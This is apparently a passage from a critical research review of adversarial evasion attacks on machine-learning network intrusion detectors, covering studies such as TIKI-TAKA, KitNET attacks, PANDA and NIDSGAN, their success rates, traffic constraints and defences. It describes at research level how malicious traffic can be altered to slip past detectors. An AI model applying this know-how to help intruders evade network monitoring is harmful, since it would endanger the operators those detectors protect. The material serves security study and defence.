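| HopSkipJump | Estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary and steps along it | 35.7% | 20.1% | 35.7% | 54,093 |
| Boundary | Starts with a large change and shrinks it while the verdict stays benign | 35.6% | 20.1% | 35.0% | 29,793 |
| NES | Estimates a gradient from verdicts on many similar inputs | 27.7% | 16.1% | 6.3% | 94,905 |

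The pointwise attack did as well as any other with far fewer queries. Its average success rate fell slightly, from 30.9% to 27.3%, when the networks also had to classify the type of intrusion.

These success rates somewhat overstate the evasion rate, because Zhang and colleagues divide by all 50,000 flows rather than only those the detector caught before the attack. All five attacks "succeeded" on 55% to 58% of the infiltration flows, whichever network they faced. Zhang and colleagues found that most attempts that survived their defences had needed only one query, which means the detector had already missed the original flow. Infiltration makes up 10.4% of the sample, so it could account for nearly 6 percentage points of each success rate. Leaving those flows out lowers the highest rate from 35.7% to roughly 33%.

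The averages also obscure large differences between types of attack. The pointwise method hid almost none of the flows from the denial-of-service tool Hulk, but 68% of those from the distributed tool HOIC. On SlowHTTPTest, a slow denial-of-service attack, it succeeded 99% of the time against the fully connected network and never against the convolutional one. A different mix of traffic would therefore have produced a different ranking of the networks.

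Zhang and colleagues describe the attacker as altering only time-based features, but their measurements show that the attacks relied more on volume. Gaps between packets changed by about 2% on average and active and idle times hardly at all, while the number of forward packets per sub-flow changed by 11.5%. The number of backward packets, which the victim sends, changed by 6.5%. The rules exclude many impossible flows but probably not all, because they keep fixed some features that depend on the same packets, such as packets per second. Nobody converted the altered flows back into packets.

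The attacker may also be unable to tell whether a flow evaded the detector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an acknowledgement from the victim shows that the flow got through. That works if the detector blocks traffic, but if it only raises an alarm, the victim acknowledges the flow whether or not it was detected.

They also ran white-box attacks, mainly to produce training material for a defence. These attacks could use the gradient and edit any feature, though still by no more than 20%. The iterated gradient attack succeeded 91% of the time on average, about three times as often as the pointwise attack. Because the attacker gained both knowledge of the detector and freedom to edit more features, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

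### Voting, retraining and watching for queries

The simplest of the three TIKI-TAKA defences passes a flow only if all three networks classify it as benign. Attack success rates fell to between 8.0% and 13.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic. Voting helps because an altered flow that fools one network often fails against another. Only 22% of the flows altered to fool the fully connected network also fooled the convolutional one, although 70% of those made for the convolutional network, the harder target, also fooled the fully connected one.

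Retraining the networks on altered flows helped less, cutting the attacks' average success rate by 5.8 percentage points, to about 17%. (The paper's text gives 5.78% as the new rate, but its chart shows that this is the size of the drop.) NES's success rate against the LSTM network rose after retraining, from 6.3% to 18.8%.

The last defence detects the attacker's successive queries, which resemble each other because each is a slightly altered version of the one before. For every sender's address, the system stores up to 500 recent flows in a compressed form. If a new flow's average distance to its 200 nearest neighbours in that store is too small, the system can block the address. This defence caught most attacks at their 201st query and all of them by the 208th. Added to the retrained networks, it reduced success rates to about 6% for four of the attacks and to zero for NES. That 6% is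 close to the share of infiltration flows that had probably passed unaltered.

This is a good result against these five algorithms, but Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who spreads the queries over many addresses, which would fill each store more slowly. They report no false alarms from the query detector, but they tested it on simulated streams of the same data they used to train it. Machines that send near-identical traffic all day, such as the cameras in the Kitsune network, would be a harder test.

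Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 10,000 malicious flows from CIC-IDS2017. With retraining and query detection in place, no attack succeeded on any class of traffic except infiltration, where four of the five attacks still had a success rate of 33.3%. CIC-IDS2017 contains only 36 infiltration flows, so that rate corresponds to at most 12 flows.

### Features that have to change together

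Limits on single features are not enough, because changing one feature of a flow often forces others to change. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues built such dependencies into an attack in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They started from the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP), which restricts the values that other features can take. For instance, a UDP flow cannot carry TCP flags. They found the restrictions by recording which features occur with each protocol in the training data. In NSL-KDD, 112 features occur with TCP, 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP, counting each network service as a separate feature.

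The attack is a version of the saliency-map method that can raise or lower the chosen feature. If it changes the service of a UDP flow from TFTP to FTP, which runs only over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that never occurs with TCP to zero. All later changes must be valid for a TCP flow.

These rules hardly hindered the attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the flows attempted from NSL-KDD and all of those from UNSW-NB15. It altered about four features per flow on NSL-KDD. Sheatsley and colleagues also combined the most frequent changes into a fixed recipe that an attacker can apply to any flow without further calculation. A recipe of six changes worked every time on NSL-KDD, even against networks trained on different parts of the data. It was less effective against other kinds of model, succeeding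 16% to 50% of the time against decision trees.

They conclude that network constraints add no robustness. But the detectors they attacked were already weak, with accuracies of 77% and 75%. In one NSL-KDD run, the detector misclassified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test flows (39%) as benign before anyone altered them, so the attack only had to hide the rest. A near-perfect evasion rate against such a detector is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a better one.

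Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, although the two papers have three authors in common, including the lead author. Here the team learned constraints among all the features, using an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that some real flow breaks. Suppose the training flows include SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both. Two rules survive:

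(protocol = TCP or service ∈ {DNS, NTP}) and (protocol = UDP or service ∈ {SSH, DNS})

Together they forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, even though no one specified how these services work. The method first groups the values of continuous features, such as packet rates, into ranges.

When an altered flow breaks a rule, a logic solver tries to repair it by keeping most features as the attack left them and searching for values of the others that satisfy every rule. Repairs often failed for flows altered by projected gradient descent, a standard form of the iterated gradient attack that tends to change every feature a little. The team therefore designed an attack that changes one feature at a time and leaves less to repair.

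The experiments used NSL-KDD, cut down to 11 features, and a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the examples from standard attacks broke the learned rules, and enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. The typical effects were smaller.

The two studies disagree mainly because their rules forbid different changes. The protocol rules check only the link between each feature and the protocol, and they allow an attack to turn a UDP flow into a TCP flow whenever that helps. The learned rules cover combinations of any features, and a separate limit keeps each feature within the range observed for that type of attack. The scoring also favours the defender, since an example that the solver could not repair within its budget counts as correctly classified, even though a larger budget might have been enough. Learned rules can also forbid legitimate traffic that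 is missing from the training data. Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues tried to limit this by using the most permissive set of rules their method can learn.

*Constraining adversarial attacks on network intrusion detection systems* combines four types of constraint: which features can change, which values they can take, how they depend on each other, and whether the altered data keeps its original distribution. On two intrusion datasets, these constraints significantly affected the success of white-box attacks. Overall, realistic constraints seem to make evasion harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends on which constraints a study enforces.

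### Larger comparisons in 2026

The broadest recent evaluation, by Alatawi, enforces none of them. It covers eight adversarial attacks and fifteen models on 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several intrusion datasets into one format and contains twenty types of network attack. Alatawi computed the altered flows against one neural network and then tested them on the other fourteen models, as an attacker with a substitute model would.

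Alatawi trained all fifteen models on flows labelled normal or attack, so none is an anomaly detector. The paper's introduction could suggest otherwise, because it describes anomaly-based systems as ones that use machine learning to spot deviations from normal traffic. Only two of the models are neural networks, and the rest are mostly tree-based or linear classifiers.

On clean data, the models caught 87% of malicious flows on average. With altered flows added to the test set, the average fell to 67%. That second figure understates the damage, because more than half of the malicious flows in the mixed set were unaltered. The size of each group is known, so the detection rate for altered flows alone can be worked out:

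| Model | Clean attacks caught | Altered attacks caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used to compute the attacks | 92% | 18% |
| Other neural network | 91% | 68% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 75% |
| Average of all fifteen | 87% | 44% |

The average implies that about 56% of the altered flows passed, which matches the body of the paper, although the abstract gives 41%. The network that supplied the gradients did far worse than the other neural network, so a white-box result can greatly overstate how well the same attack would work on a similar model that the attacker has not seen. Single-step and iterated gradient attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, had median success rates between 82% and 88%, while the saliency-map attack was among the least successful. Alatawi's best defence, an adversarially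 trained ensemble, let only 3% of the altered flows through, but it had trained on examples from the same eight attacks.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether some categories of malicious traffic are easier to disguise than others. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a set of 1.2 million flows from smart devices, and trained three classifiers to sort them into benign traffic and eleven types of attack. Two are neural networks, an LSTM and one they call convolutional, although it consists of six fully connected layers. The third is a random forest, which they attacked with examples computed against the "convolutional" network.

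The forest had the best accuracy on clean data, 99.98%, but lost 73 percentage points when each feature was changed by at most 0.01 standard deviations. The "convolutional" network still had 95.5% accuracy after a change of the same size, and the LSTM's result was between the two. The effect also depended strongly on the category of attack. The F1 score fell by as much as 78% for reconnaissance, such as port scans and ping sweeps, but by only 0.04% for password guessing under similar conditions.

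Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's collapse to the sharp thresholds at which decision trees split the data. Those thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because LightGBM also consists of trees and held up best of the models listed above. The choice of features may have contributed, since Raj and colleagues include each flow's ID, port numbers and timestamp. A model can score almost perfectly by learning when each attack took place in the recording. A small shift in the timestamp could then mislead it, and that failure would reflect the dataset more than forests in general.

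Their accuracy figures also count errors other than evasion. If the model mistakes a port scan for a ping sweep, its accuracy drops, but the operator still gets an alarm. False alarms lower accuracy too, because the attacks also altered benign flows. Raj and colleagues describe reconnaissance as vulnerable in every type of model, but part of their evidence is a "CLEVER score" that they calculate as the average distance between flows of the same class. That number depends only on the data, so it would be the same for any model.

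The TIKI-TAKA results are another reason not to generalise about types of network attack, since how easy a type is to disguise seems to depend on the model as much as on the attack. The pointwise attack hid none of the SSH password guessing from the fully connected network, but half of it from each of the other two models.

### Whether the altered traffic is still an attack

A report from the University of Sannio raises the more basic objection that editing may distort a malicious flow until it no longer belongs to its class. For example, a flood slowed to the pace of ordinary browsing is no longer a flood. A detector would be correct to label it benign, but the experiment would count this as a successful evasion.

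The objection is strongest when the attack can change a flow's basic character. In experiments by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, the attack often changed the network service to IRC, a chat protocol, because nearly all IRC flows in NSL-KDD are benign. The result obeys the protocol rules, but a denial-of-service attack on a web server cannot become a chat session and still bring down the server. Sheatsley and colleagues accept that altered traffic must keep its malicious behaviour. They say they did not check this because what counts as a successful denial of service depends on the target, and the network behind such old data is hard to rebuild.

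The researchers tried to answer indirectly the objection that altered flows might no longer be attacks. An intruder must leave alone any features the attack depends on, so they froze randomly chosen sets of features and altered only the rest. The success rate began to fall when only about 12 of the 41 features could change, and it was still just under 50% with five. This shows that evasion does not rely on a few particular features, but not that the altered flows still worked as attacks, because a random set of five may well include something the attack needs.

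Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by keeping every feature within the range observed for that type of attack. If distributed floods in the data have normalised packet rates between 0.75 and 1, the altered flood's rate must stay in that range. This rules out the flood at browsing speed. The safeguard is only partial, because each feature can be within its range while the combination matches no real flood.

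Distortion is a much less convincing explanation for the TIKI-TAKA results. Successful pointwise attacks changed the 22 editable features by 0.44% on average, equivalent to changing a single feature by about 10%. Changes that small are unlikely to stop a flood from being a flood. The more serious doubt is whether any sequence of packets could produce the altered flows. Both problems can inflate an evasion rate, but limiting the size of the changes addresses only distortion.

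Impossible flows could also bias a comparison between kinds of detector. A classifier may well accept them, while an autoencoder will often reconstruct them badly. Letting an attack produce such flows may therefore help it more against supervised detectors, which could make those detectors look more vulnerable than they would be to an intruder who has to send real packets.

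## Experiments that edit the inputs of anomaly detectors

Clements and colleagues edited the rescaled inputs of KitNET, the model inside Kitsune, and changed as few as 1.38 features on average. That figure probably describes how easily an attacker can cause false alarms, and evasion seems to have been considerably harder. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, instead report that changing this few features can get malicious traffic past Kitsune. If they are right, KitNET is even easier to fool than the NSL-KDD classifier that Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues evaded by changing about four features per flow.

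### Four classifier attacks on KitNET

Clements and colleagues rebuilt Kitsune in TensorFlow. The rebuilt version's scores differed from the original's by less than a millionth on average. They used the Mirai botnet capture and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They also added the two-output layer that gives KitNET the output format of a classifier, so they could run attacks from the Cleverhans library.

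They first tried thresholds from 0 to 20. At 20, the detector missed all the malicious packets. They judged thresholds between 0.05 and 1 suitable and used 1 for the attacks.

Clements and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 packets in each of two tests. For what they call "integrity" attacks, they chose benign packets at random. In the tables, a change of 1 equals the feature's whole range in the training traffic.

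| "Integrity" attack | Success | Features changed | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance | Largest change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.08 |
| Saliency map | 100% | 2.33 | 10.7 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100 | 7.44 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Elastic-net | 100% | 1.21 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.49 |

(The paper gives 1.8 as the largest change for the fast gradient sign method. That must be a misprint for 1.08, because the method moves every feature by the same amount and 100 features account for a total of 108.)

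For the "availability" attacks, they chose the 1,000 packets with scores closest to the threshold.

| "Availability" attack | Success | Features changed | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean distance | Largest change to one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 4% | 100 | 78.0 | 7.79 | 0.78 |
| Saliency map | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100 | 22.0 | 8.50 | 5.61 |
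| Elastic-net | 100% | 8.74 | 21.7 | 8.14 | 3.60 |

The figure of 1.38 features is in the paper's abstract but in neither table. The nearest result is the elastic-net attack's average of 1.21.

### Evasion or false alarms?

Clements and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that gets malicious traffic past the detector, and an availability attack as one that makes benign traffic look malicious. Yet they state that they ran the integrity attacks on benign packets. A benign packet normally scores below the detection threshold, so an attack can change its classification only by raising the score and causing a false alarm, which their own definition makes an availability attack.

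Other details suggest that the names are swapped. Alongside the availability results, Clements and colleagues warn that many malicious inputs fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1, which would be relevant only if those attacks started from malicious packets. They also suggest that the availability attacks were harder partly because the threshold is "much closer to the benign input data". But a threshold close to the benign data makes it easier to push a benign packet over it and harder to bring a malicious packet back under it, so their explanation fits the results only if the "availability" attacks were attempts at evasion.

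The swapped labels on the added output layer may be the cause. With the labels as printed and a threshold of 1, an ordinary benign packet with a score of 0.1 gets 0.1 for "benign" and 1.9 for "malicious". If the software used the same labels, an attack meant to turn "malicious" inputs into "benign" ones would have selected packets like this one and raised their scores.

The size of the changes is consistent with this. The elastic-net attack moved one feature of a benign packet by about 4.5 times that feature's training range. KitNET's autoencoders cannot output values outside the training range, so their reconstruction of the altered feature would be off by at least 3.5 times that range, which would make a normal packet look highly anomalous.

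The small changes probably caused false alarms, and evasion probably took the larger ones. But "benign" could still be the mistake, and the integrity attacks could have started from malicious packets, in which case the explanation about the threshold would be backwards. Clements and colleagues later reworded much of the paper but kept the tables, the definitions and the statement about benign inputs, so the revision does not show which reading is correct.

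On that reading, the elastic-net attack had to change almost nine features to evade KitNET, and the total change was more than four times that needed for a false alarm. The fast gradient sign method evaded it only 4% of the time, and the saliency-map attack never did. These results are consistent with the argument about imitation, since shifting every feature by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does, is more likely to break the regularities of benign traffic than to restore them.

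The evasion results may also overstate how effective the attack is. The 1,000 packets closest to the threshold should be among the easiest malicious packets to disguise, and those with higher scores would probably need larger changes. The threshold of 1.0 is also at the top of the range that Clements and colleagues considered suitable. A lower threshold would have required the attacker to reduce the score further.

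Even so, the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks succeeded every time in both tests. However the labels should be assigned, an attacker with full knowledge of KitNET and free control of its inputs could evade it on these packets. The experiment does not support the claim that changing one or two features is enough.

Clements and colleagues then tuned the elastic-net attack by varying *β*, the weight on the absolute distance, while keeping the weight on success at 450. At *β* = 0.00001, the attack changed 97 features by a total of 5.95. At 0.1, it changed 1.09 features by a total of 3.86 and still always succeeded. These totals are close to those for the benign packets, so the tuned results probably describe false alarms too. The weakness still matters to operators, because a single feature far outside its training range may be enough to set off KitNET.

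### An attack designed for autoencoders

In *U-ASG*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) designed an attack on autoencoder-based detectors. According to Alatwi and Morisset, the attack starts with a record that the detector has classified as anomalous and makes small changes until the detector accepts it as normal. The attacker knows the training data, the model's parameters and the threshold, and does not change features such as the protocol and network service.

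Yang and colleagues tested the U-ASG attack on the KDD Cup 1999 dataset. It worked better against an ordinary autoencoder than against a variational one, which encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. They measured the evasion rate, which is the share of detected anomalies that the detector accepted after the attack altered them. U-ASG's rate was about 20% higher than that of an earlier attack called AT-VAE.

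Keeping the service fixed prevents a denial-of-service attack from being disguised as a chat session, as happened in the NSL-KDD experiments. It does not ensure that the other features remain consistent with each other, or that packets could produce them. The data are also old and simulated. U-ASG is therefore good evidence that an informed attacker can lower an autoencoder's score, but weaker evidence of how often an intruder could do so on a present-day network.

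### Attacks that query the detector

In *Black Box Attacks on Deep Anomaly Detectors*, Kuppa, Grzonkowski and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the model and can submit only a limited number of queries. Their attack relies on the idea that real traffic occupies a small part of the space of possible feature values. Features rise and fall together, so the data lies near a curved surface called a manifold.

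The attacker collects the detector's responses to a set of samples and uses them to approximate this surface and estimate the detector's threshold. The attacker then needs fewer further queries because it no longer has to search directions in which traffic rarely varies. The attack then generates altered flows within small spherical regions, limiting both the size of the changes and the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

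Kuppa and colleagues tested the attack on data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against seven detectors that compute their anomaly scores in very different ways:

| Detector | What makes a flow anomalous |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | The network reconstructs it badly |
| DAGMM | Its compressed code and reconstruction error are improbable together |
| AnoGAN | A generator trained on normal data cannot produce a close match |
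| ALAD | An encoder and generator trained against discriminators reconstruct it badly |
| Deep SVDD | A network maps it far from the centre of the normal data |
| One-class support vector machine | It lies outside a boundary around the normal data |
| Isolation forest | A few random splits are enough to separate it from other data |

Alatwi and Morisset report a success rate of more than 70% against each of these detectors. One of them, the isolation forest, has no useful gradient, so the result is evidence that neither replacing the autoencoder nor removing the gradient is enough to stop evasion.

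The TIKI-TAKA attacks on supervised networks used the same dataset, and the best of them succeeded only about 36% of the time. The TIKI-TAKA attacker could edit only 22 features, each by at most 20%, while Kuppa and colleagues limited the changes in other ways, so the difference in success rates does not show that anomaly detectors are twice as easy to evade.

Researchers disagree about how much this attacker knows. Kuppa and colleagues call the attack black-box, whereas *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) classifies it as grey-box, but the label matters less than the feedback the attack needs.

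### When the attacker sees only alarms

An anomaly score is much more useful to an attacker than an alarm. An attacker who can see the score can change each feature slightly, one at a time, and measure how the score changes. For a detector with Kitsune's 115 features, this takes 116 queries, including one for the unaltered input, and gives an estimate of the whole gradient. The attacker can then follow that gradient without knowing the model's weights.

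An alarm shows the attacker only whether a flow's score is above the threshold. If a malicious flow scores 10 and the threshold is 1, lowering the score to 9 still triggers the alarm, so the attacker cannot tell that the change helped. The gradient method therefore fails until the score is close to the threshold.

The attacker can instead start with a benign flow that the detector accepts and search along the line between it and the malicious flow. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. Ten queries are enough to locate a point on the detector's decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker can then move along the boundary in search of a point closer to the malicious flow. But every such point partly mixes benign and malicious features, and may no longer describe a working attack.

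For image classifiers, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Hard-label Manifolds* that attacks using only the final verdict have performed about as well as attacks that use gradients. Hiding the score therefore forces an attacker to make more queries but does not necessarily prevent the attack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say in *DTA* that a conventional query-based attack usually takes thousands of queries, which a defended system could easily notice.

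Kitsune is also difficult to probe because its features depend on a sender's recent packets. Each test packet changes the statistics for the packets that follow, so the attacker cannot treat successive results as independent measurements. Apruzzese and colleagues expect that most intruders will not see the detector's results at all, and these intruders have to test their attacks on a different model.

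### Attacks on a substitute autoencoder

Alatwi and Morisset describe an attack by Qiu and colleagues, who built a copy of Kitsune using 10% of its training data. Qiu's team used saliency maps to find the features that most influenced the copy's decisions, then altered those features with a gradient method. In one scenario the attacker hid botnet traffic, and in another made benign video traffic cause false alarms. The success rate was above 95%.

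This is a high rate for an attack without access to Kitsune's weights, but the attacker still needs a lot of inside information. For a capture with a million training packets, 10% would be 100,000 packets from the victim's network. An outsider would not normally have these, although an intruder who already controlled a device on that network might be able to record some.

Zhang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Toward Transferable Adversarial Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, studied which substitute model gives the best results against a different autoencoder. They allowed only changes that respect network constraints. Iterative attacks did better than single-step ones, but techniques that help adversarial images transfer between models were not very effective. The researchers attribute this to how few features an attacker can change in network traffic.

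To solve this, they simplified the substitute autoencoder by removing its activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, while keeping the rest of its structure. Adversarial examples computed on this linear autoencoder transferred significantly better, both for attacks that follow gradients directly and for those that solve an optimisation problem.

The mathematics of linear autoencoders suggests a reason. A fully trained one projects an input *x* onto a flat surface, so the difference *r* = *x* − *x̂* is perpendicular to that surface. The correction term *Jᵀr* in the gradient is then zero, which leaves:

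∇ₓ ‖r‖² = 2 (x − x̂)

Each step along this gradient moves the traffic straight towards its reconstruction. A nonlinear substitute's gradient also depends on bends in its surface, some of which may be due to chance in its starting weights. The flat surface captures only the broad relationships between features, which other autoencoders trained on similar traffic have probably learned too.

That explanation assumes that the attacker has traffic similar to the target's training data. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS*, argue more generally that transfer attacks are less feasible in practice when they assume that the substitute closely resembles the target. This limitation is serious for anomaly detectors because normal traffic may differ considerably between two networks, even if their operators install the same software.

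PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues, also uses a substitute autoencoder, but it represents traffic as images. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes how it works. Each packet becomes a row of 235 bits that encode its addresses, ports, length and the time since the previous packet. A stack of 235 rows forms a square image, which the attacker can convert back into packets. The attacker trains the substitute on images of benign traffic, then uses the fast gradient sign method to alter only the 32 columns that encode timing.

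Bunzel and Siwakoti reproduced the attack on port scans, service detection and ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network. Their formula also has a problem with direction, because it adds the gradient of the reconstruction error to the input. This increases the error, but evasion requires reducing it. The formula could be a misprint, but they also chose 0.5 as the best step size for evasion because the reconstruction error peaked there.

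In the reproduction, the alterations seem to have made the traffic more unusual. For camera traffic, the timing columns accounted for about 4% of the reconstruction error before the attack and 32% afterwards. The reproduction is therefore poor evidence that PANDA evades an autoencoder. The problem may be confined to the reproduction, since Swain and colleagues' original attack reportedly evaded the substitute detector and transferred to others.

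The altered images also contain values that no packet can have. A step of 0.5, for example, can leave a bit halfway between 0 and 1. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as a packet capture and read it back, its scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic. Saving it rounded the gaps between packets to whole microseconds and forced the timestamps to move forward, which undid much of the alteration.

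## Experiments that alter real traffic

The traffic that Bunzel and Siwakoti altered lost most of its ability to evade detection when they saved it as packets. Other feature-space attacks can fail for related reasons, because an intruder can only send packets and cannot set the features directly.

### Why edited features may match no possible traffic

Many features of a flow, such as its duration and average packet gap, are calculated from the same packets, so they cannot vary independently. Some records store the same byte total twice.

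In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues measured how often attacks break the relationships between a flow's features. They trained a neural-network classifier on UNSW-NB15 and attacked the 4,788 denial-of-service flows it detected, changing each editable feature by up to a tenth of its range. They then checked, among other things, whether the two byte totals agreed, whether the average packet length lay between the shortest and the longest, and whether the variance of the lengths equalled the square of their standard deviation. Every flow had passed these checks before the attack.

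| Features the attack could edit | Attack | Evasion rate | Evading flows that broke a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Single-step gradient | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Timing | Iterated gradient | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | Single-step gradient | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | Iterated gradient | 81.3% | 99.97% |
| Both | Single-step gradient | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | Iterated gradient | 80.8% | 99.8% |

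When the iterated attack edited volume features, 3,894 of its 3,895 successes described flows that could not exist. The low figure for single-step timing attacks may understate how many of those flows were impossible, because only one check involved timing. That check tested whether features of the victim's replies stayed at zero when the victim had sent none. No check compared the average gap between packets with the flow's duration.

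These figures don't rule out evasion by an attack that preserves the relationships. Some of the contradictions would be easy to repair, for instance by setting both byte totals to the same value. An impossible flow can also pass the checks. Suppose a flow has three packets, the shortest 100 bytes long and the longest 500. An average of 150 passes because it lies between the two, but the third packet must have at least 100 bytes, so the true average must be at least 233.

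Espindola and colleagues also altered the timing and lengths of packets and then extracted the features again. None of the resulting records broke a relationship between features, as expected when the same software computes every feature from the same packets. They did not report how many of the altered flows evaded the classifier.

An attacker cannot simply reverse the extractor to get packets from an edited record. An average or a maximum discards most of the information about individual packets, so many different sequences can produce the same record, and some records match no sequence. Extractors are also typically non-differentiable, as Bunzel and Siwakoti note, so the gradient shows how to change the features but not the packets. The attacker has to either change the packets and observe the effect on the features, or edit the features first and then try to find packets that produce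 them.

### Changes that keep the attack working

Hashemi and colleagues let the attacker change the timing of packets, split them, or insert decoys that the detector processes but the victim ignores. None of these changes removes anything from the original payload.

The attacker may be unable to use decoys if the network has a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites ambiguous packets so that the detector and the victim process the same traffic. Even then, delaying and splitting packets would still work. Hashemi and colleagues point out that few networks use normalisers because they slow connections and interfere with some diagnostic tools.

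The size of a change to the packets does not reliably predict its effect on the features. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) found that a minuscule change on the attacker's own computer could drastically change the features. Feature-space experiments usually treat a large distance as a sign of great effort, but this result suggests that assumption can be badly wrong.

In *PLAA*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise attacks adapted from image recognition because these may make the traffic invalid or remove its original malicious function. They designed a packet-level attack on deep neural networks to avoid both problems. The two problems need separate tests, since a sequence of valid packets can still fail to carry out the attack.

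### Three anomaly detectors

Hashemi and colleagues tested Kitsune, DAGMM and the BiGAN detector on CIC-IDS2017. They trained all three on Monday's benign traffic, which contains 11.7 million packets in 529,481 flows, and tested them on the rest of the week. They left out web attacks because detecting those requires inspecting payloads. The attacker was outside the network, had an exact copy of the detector, and could not use extra machines or addresses.

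Against Kitsune, the attacker scored each malicious packet on the local copy before sending it. If the score was near or above the threshold, the attacker searched for a delay of up to 15 seconds that would lower the score, then tried splitting the packet if the delay had not helped enough. The attacker could not edit the victim's packets but could send a decoy before one of them, which changed the recent history from which Kitsune computed its features. If nothing worked, the attacker sent the packet unchanged.

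For the two flow-based detectors, Hashemi and colleagues edited features instead of packets. They kept features of the victim's packets fixed, changed those that an attacker can set independently, and recalculated those that follow directly from the changed ones. Some features, such as the standard deviation of packet sizes, cannot be recalculated this way because they depend on the individual packets. They edited these directly only when the attack could not succeed otherwise. They also pushed the score some way below the threshold to allow for differences between the edited values and those that real packets would produce.

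They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%. The last column of the table is calculated from the two average detection rates.

| Detector | What the attack changed | Detection before | Detection after | Share of detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, with a different scoring model | Packets | 43.6% | 16.6% | 62% |
| DAGMM | Flow features | 60.8% | 35.2% | 42% |
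| BiGAN detector | Flow features | 49.3% | 35.7% | 28% |

The Kitsune result is stronger evidence than the other two that an intruder could evade an anomaly detector, because features extracted from altered packets are at least consistent with each other. But Hashemi and colleagues replaced KitNET, Kitsune's set of autoencoders, with a Gaussian mixture model, which detected the malicious traffic better. The experiment therefore tested Kitsune's features with a different scoring method and provides little evidence about reconstruction error.

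All three detectors were also weak before the attack. The test traffic contains 39.9 million benign packets, so Kitsune's 10% false positive rate means about 4 million false alarms in four days. Flagging 10% of packets at random would catch about 10% of the malicious ones, which is not far below the 16.6% that Kitsune caught under attack. An operator would have to raise the threshold to make the system usable. Detection before the attack would then be even lower, and malicious traffic would need less disguise.

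Hashemi and colleagues allowed delays of up to 15 seconds, arguing that an attack remains effective as long as its connection does not time out. That is plausible for password guessing, but a flood has to arrive quickly to overwhelm its target. Because they altered recorded traffic, they could not test whether the slower attacks still worked against a live target.

They describe the flow results as a lower bound on robustness because some of the evading features may not match any real packets. An intruder limited to real traffic might do worse than the table suggests. But the bound applies only to their search method, since a better algorithm could find evading flows that theirs missed.

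The experiment does not support a ranking of the three detectors. Kitsune lost the largest share of its detections under the stricter rules, but it also evaluates packets instead of flows and was tested against a different attack. Hashemi and colleagues did not include a classifier, so the results do not show whether training on labelled attacks would have helped.

### Classifiers under traffic constraints

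Other researchers have imposed traffic constraints on attacks against supervised detectors. Zolbayar, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, trained a generator to alter malicious flows. A discriminator tried to tell the altered flows from genuine malicious ones, and the generator minimised a loss with three parts:

L = L_evasion + 0.1 L_realism + 0.2 L_size

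The first part falls as the classifier becomes more likely to label the flow benign. The realism term falls as the discriminator becomes less able to distinguish the altered flow from real attack traffic. The size term penalises changes whose Euclidean length exceeds a set limit, typically 0.3.

NIDSGAN does not change the features that each type of attack needs, or categorical features such as the protocol. It also applies protocol rules like those of Sheatsley and colleagues, and keeps every other feature within the range recorded for that type of attack.

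Zolbayar and colleagues attacked three deep classifiers, two of them from earlier research, on the NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 datasets. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on average when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, 85% when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier on the target's classifications, and 70% when the attacker had at most 740 flows for that training.

The attack's success differed greatly between the datasets, which the averages don't show. With only 140 flows for training the substitute, it evaded the CIC-IDS2017 classifiers 90% to 96% of the time and the NSL-KDD classifiers 19% to 27% of the time. Zolbayar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the wider feature ranges in the larger dataset, which give the attacker more room to change the traffic. Measured robustness therefore depends on how many examples of each attack a dataset contains.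 A rare attack with a narrow recorded range will look hard to disguise, even if an intruder could vary it freely.

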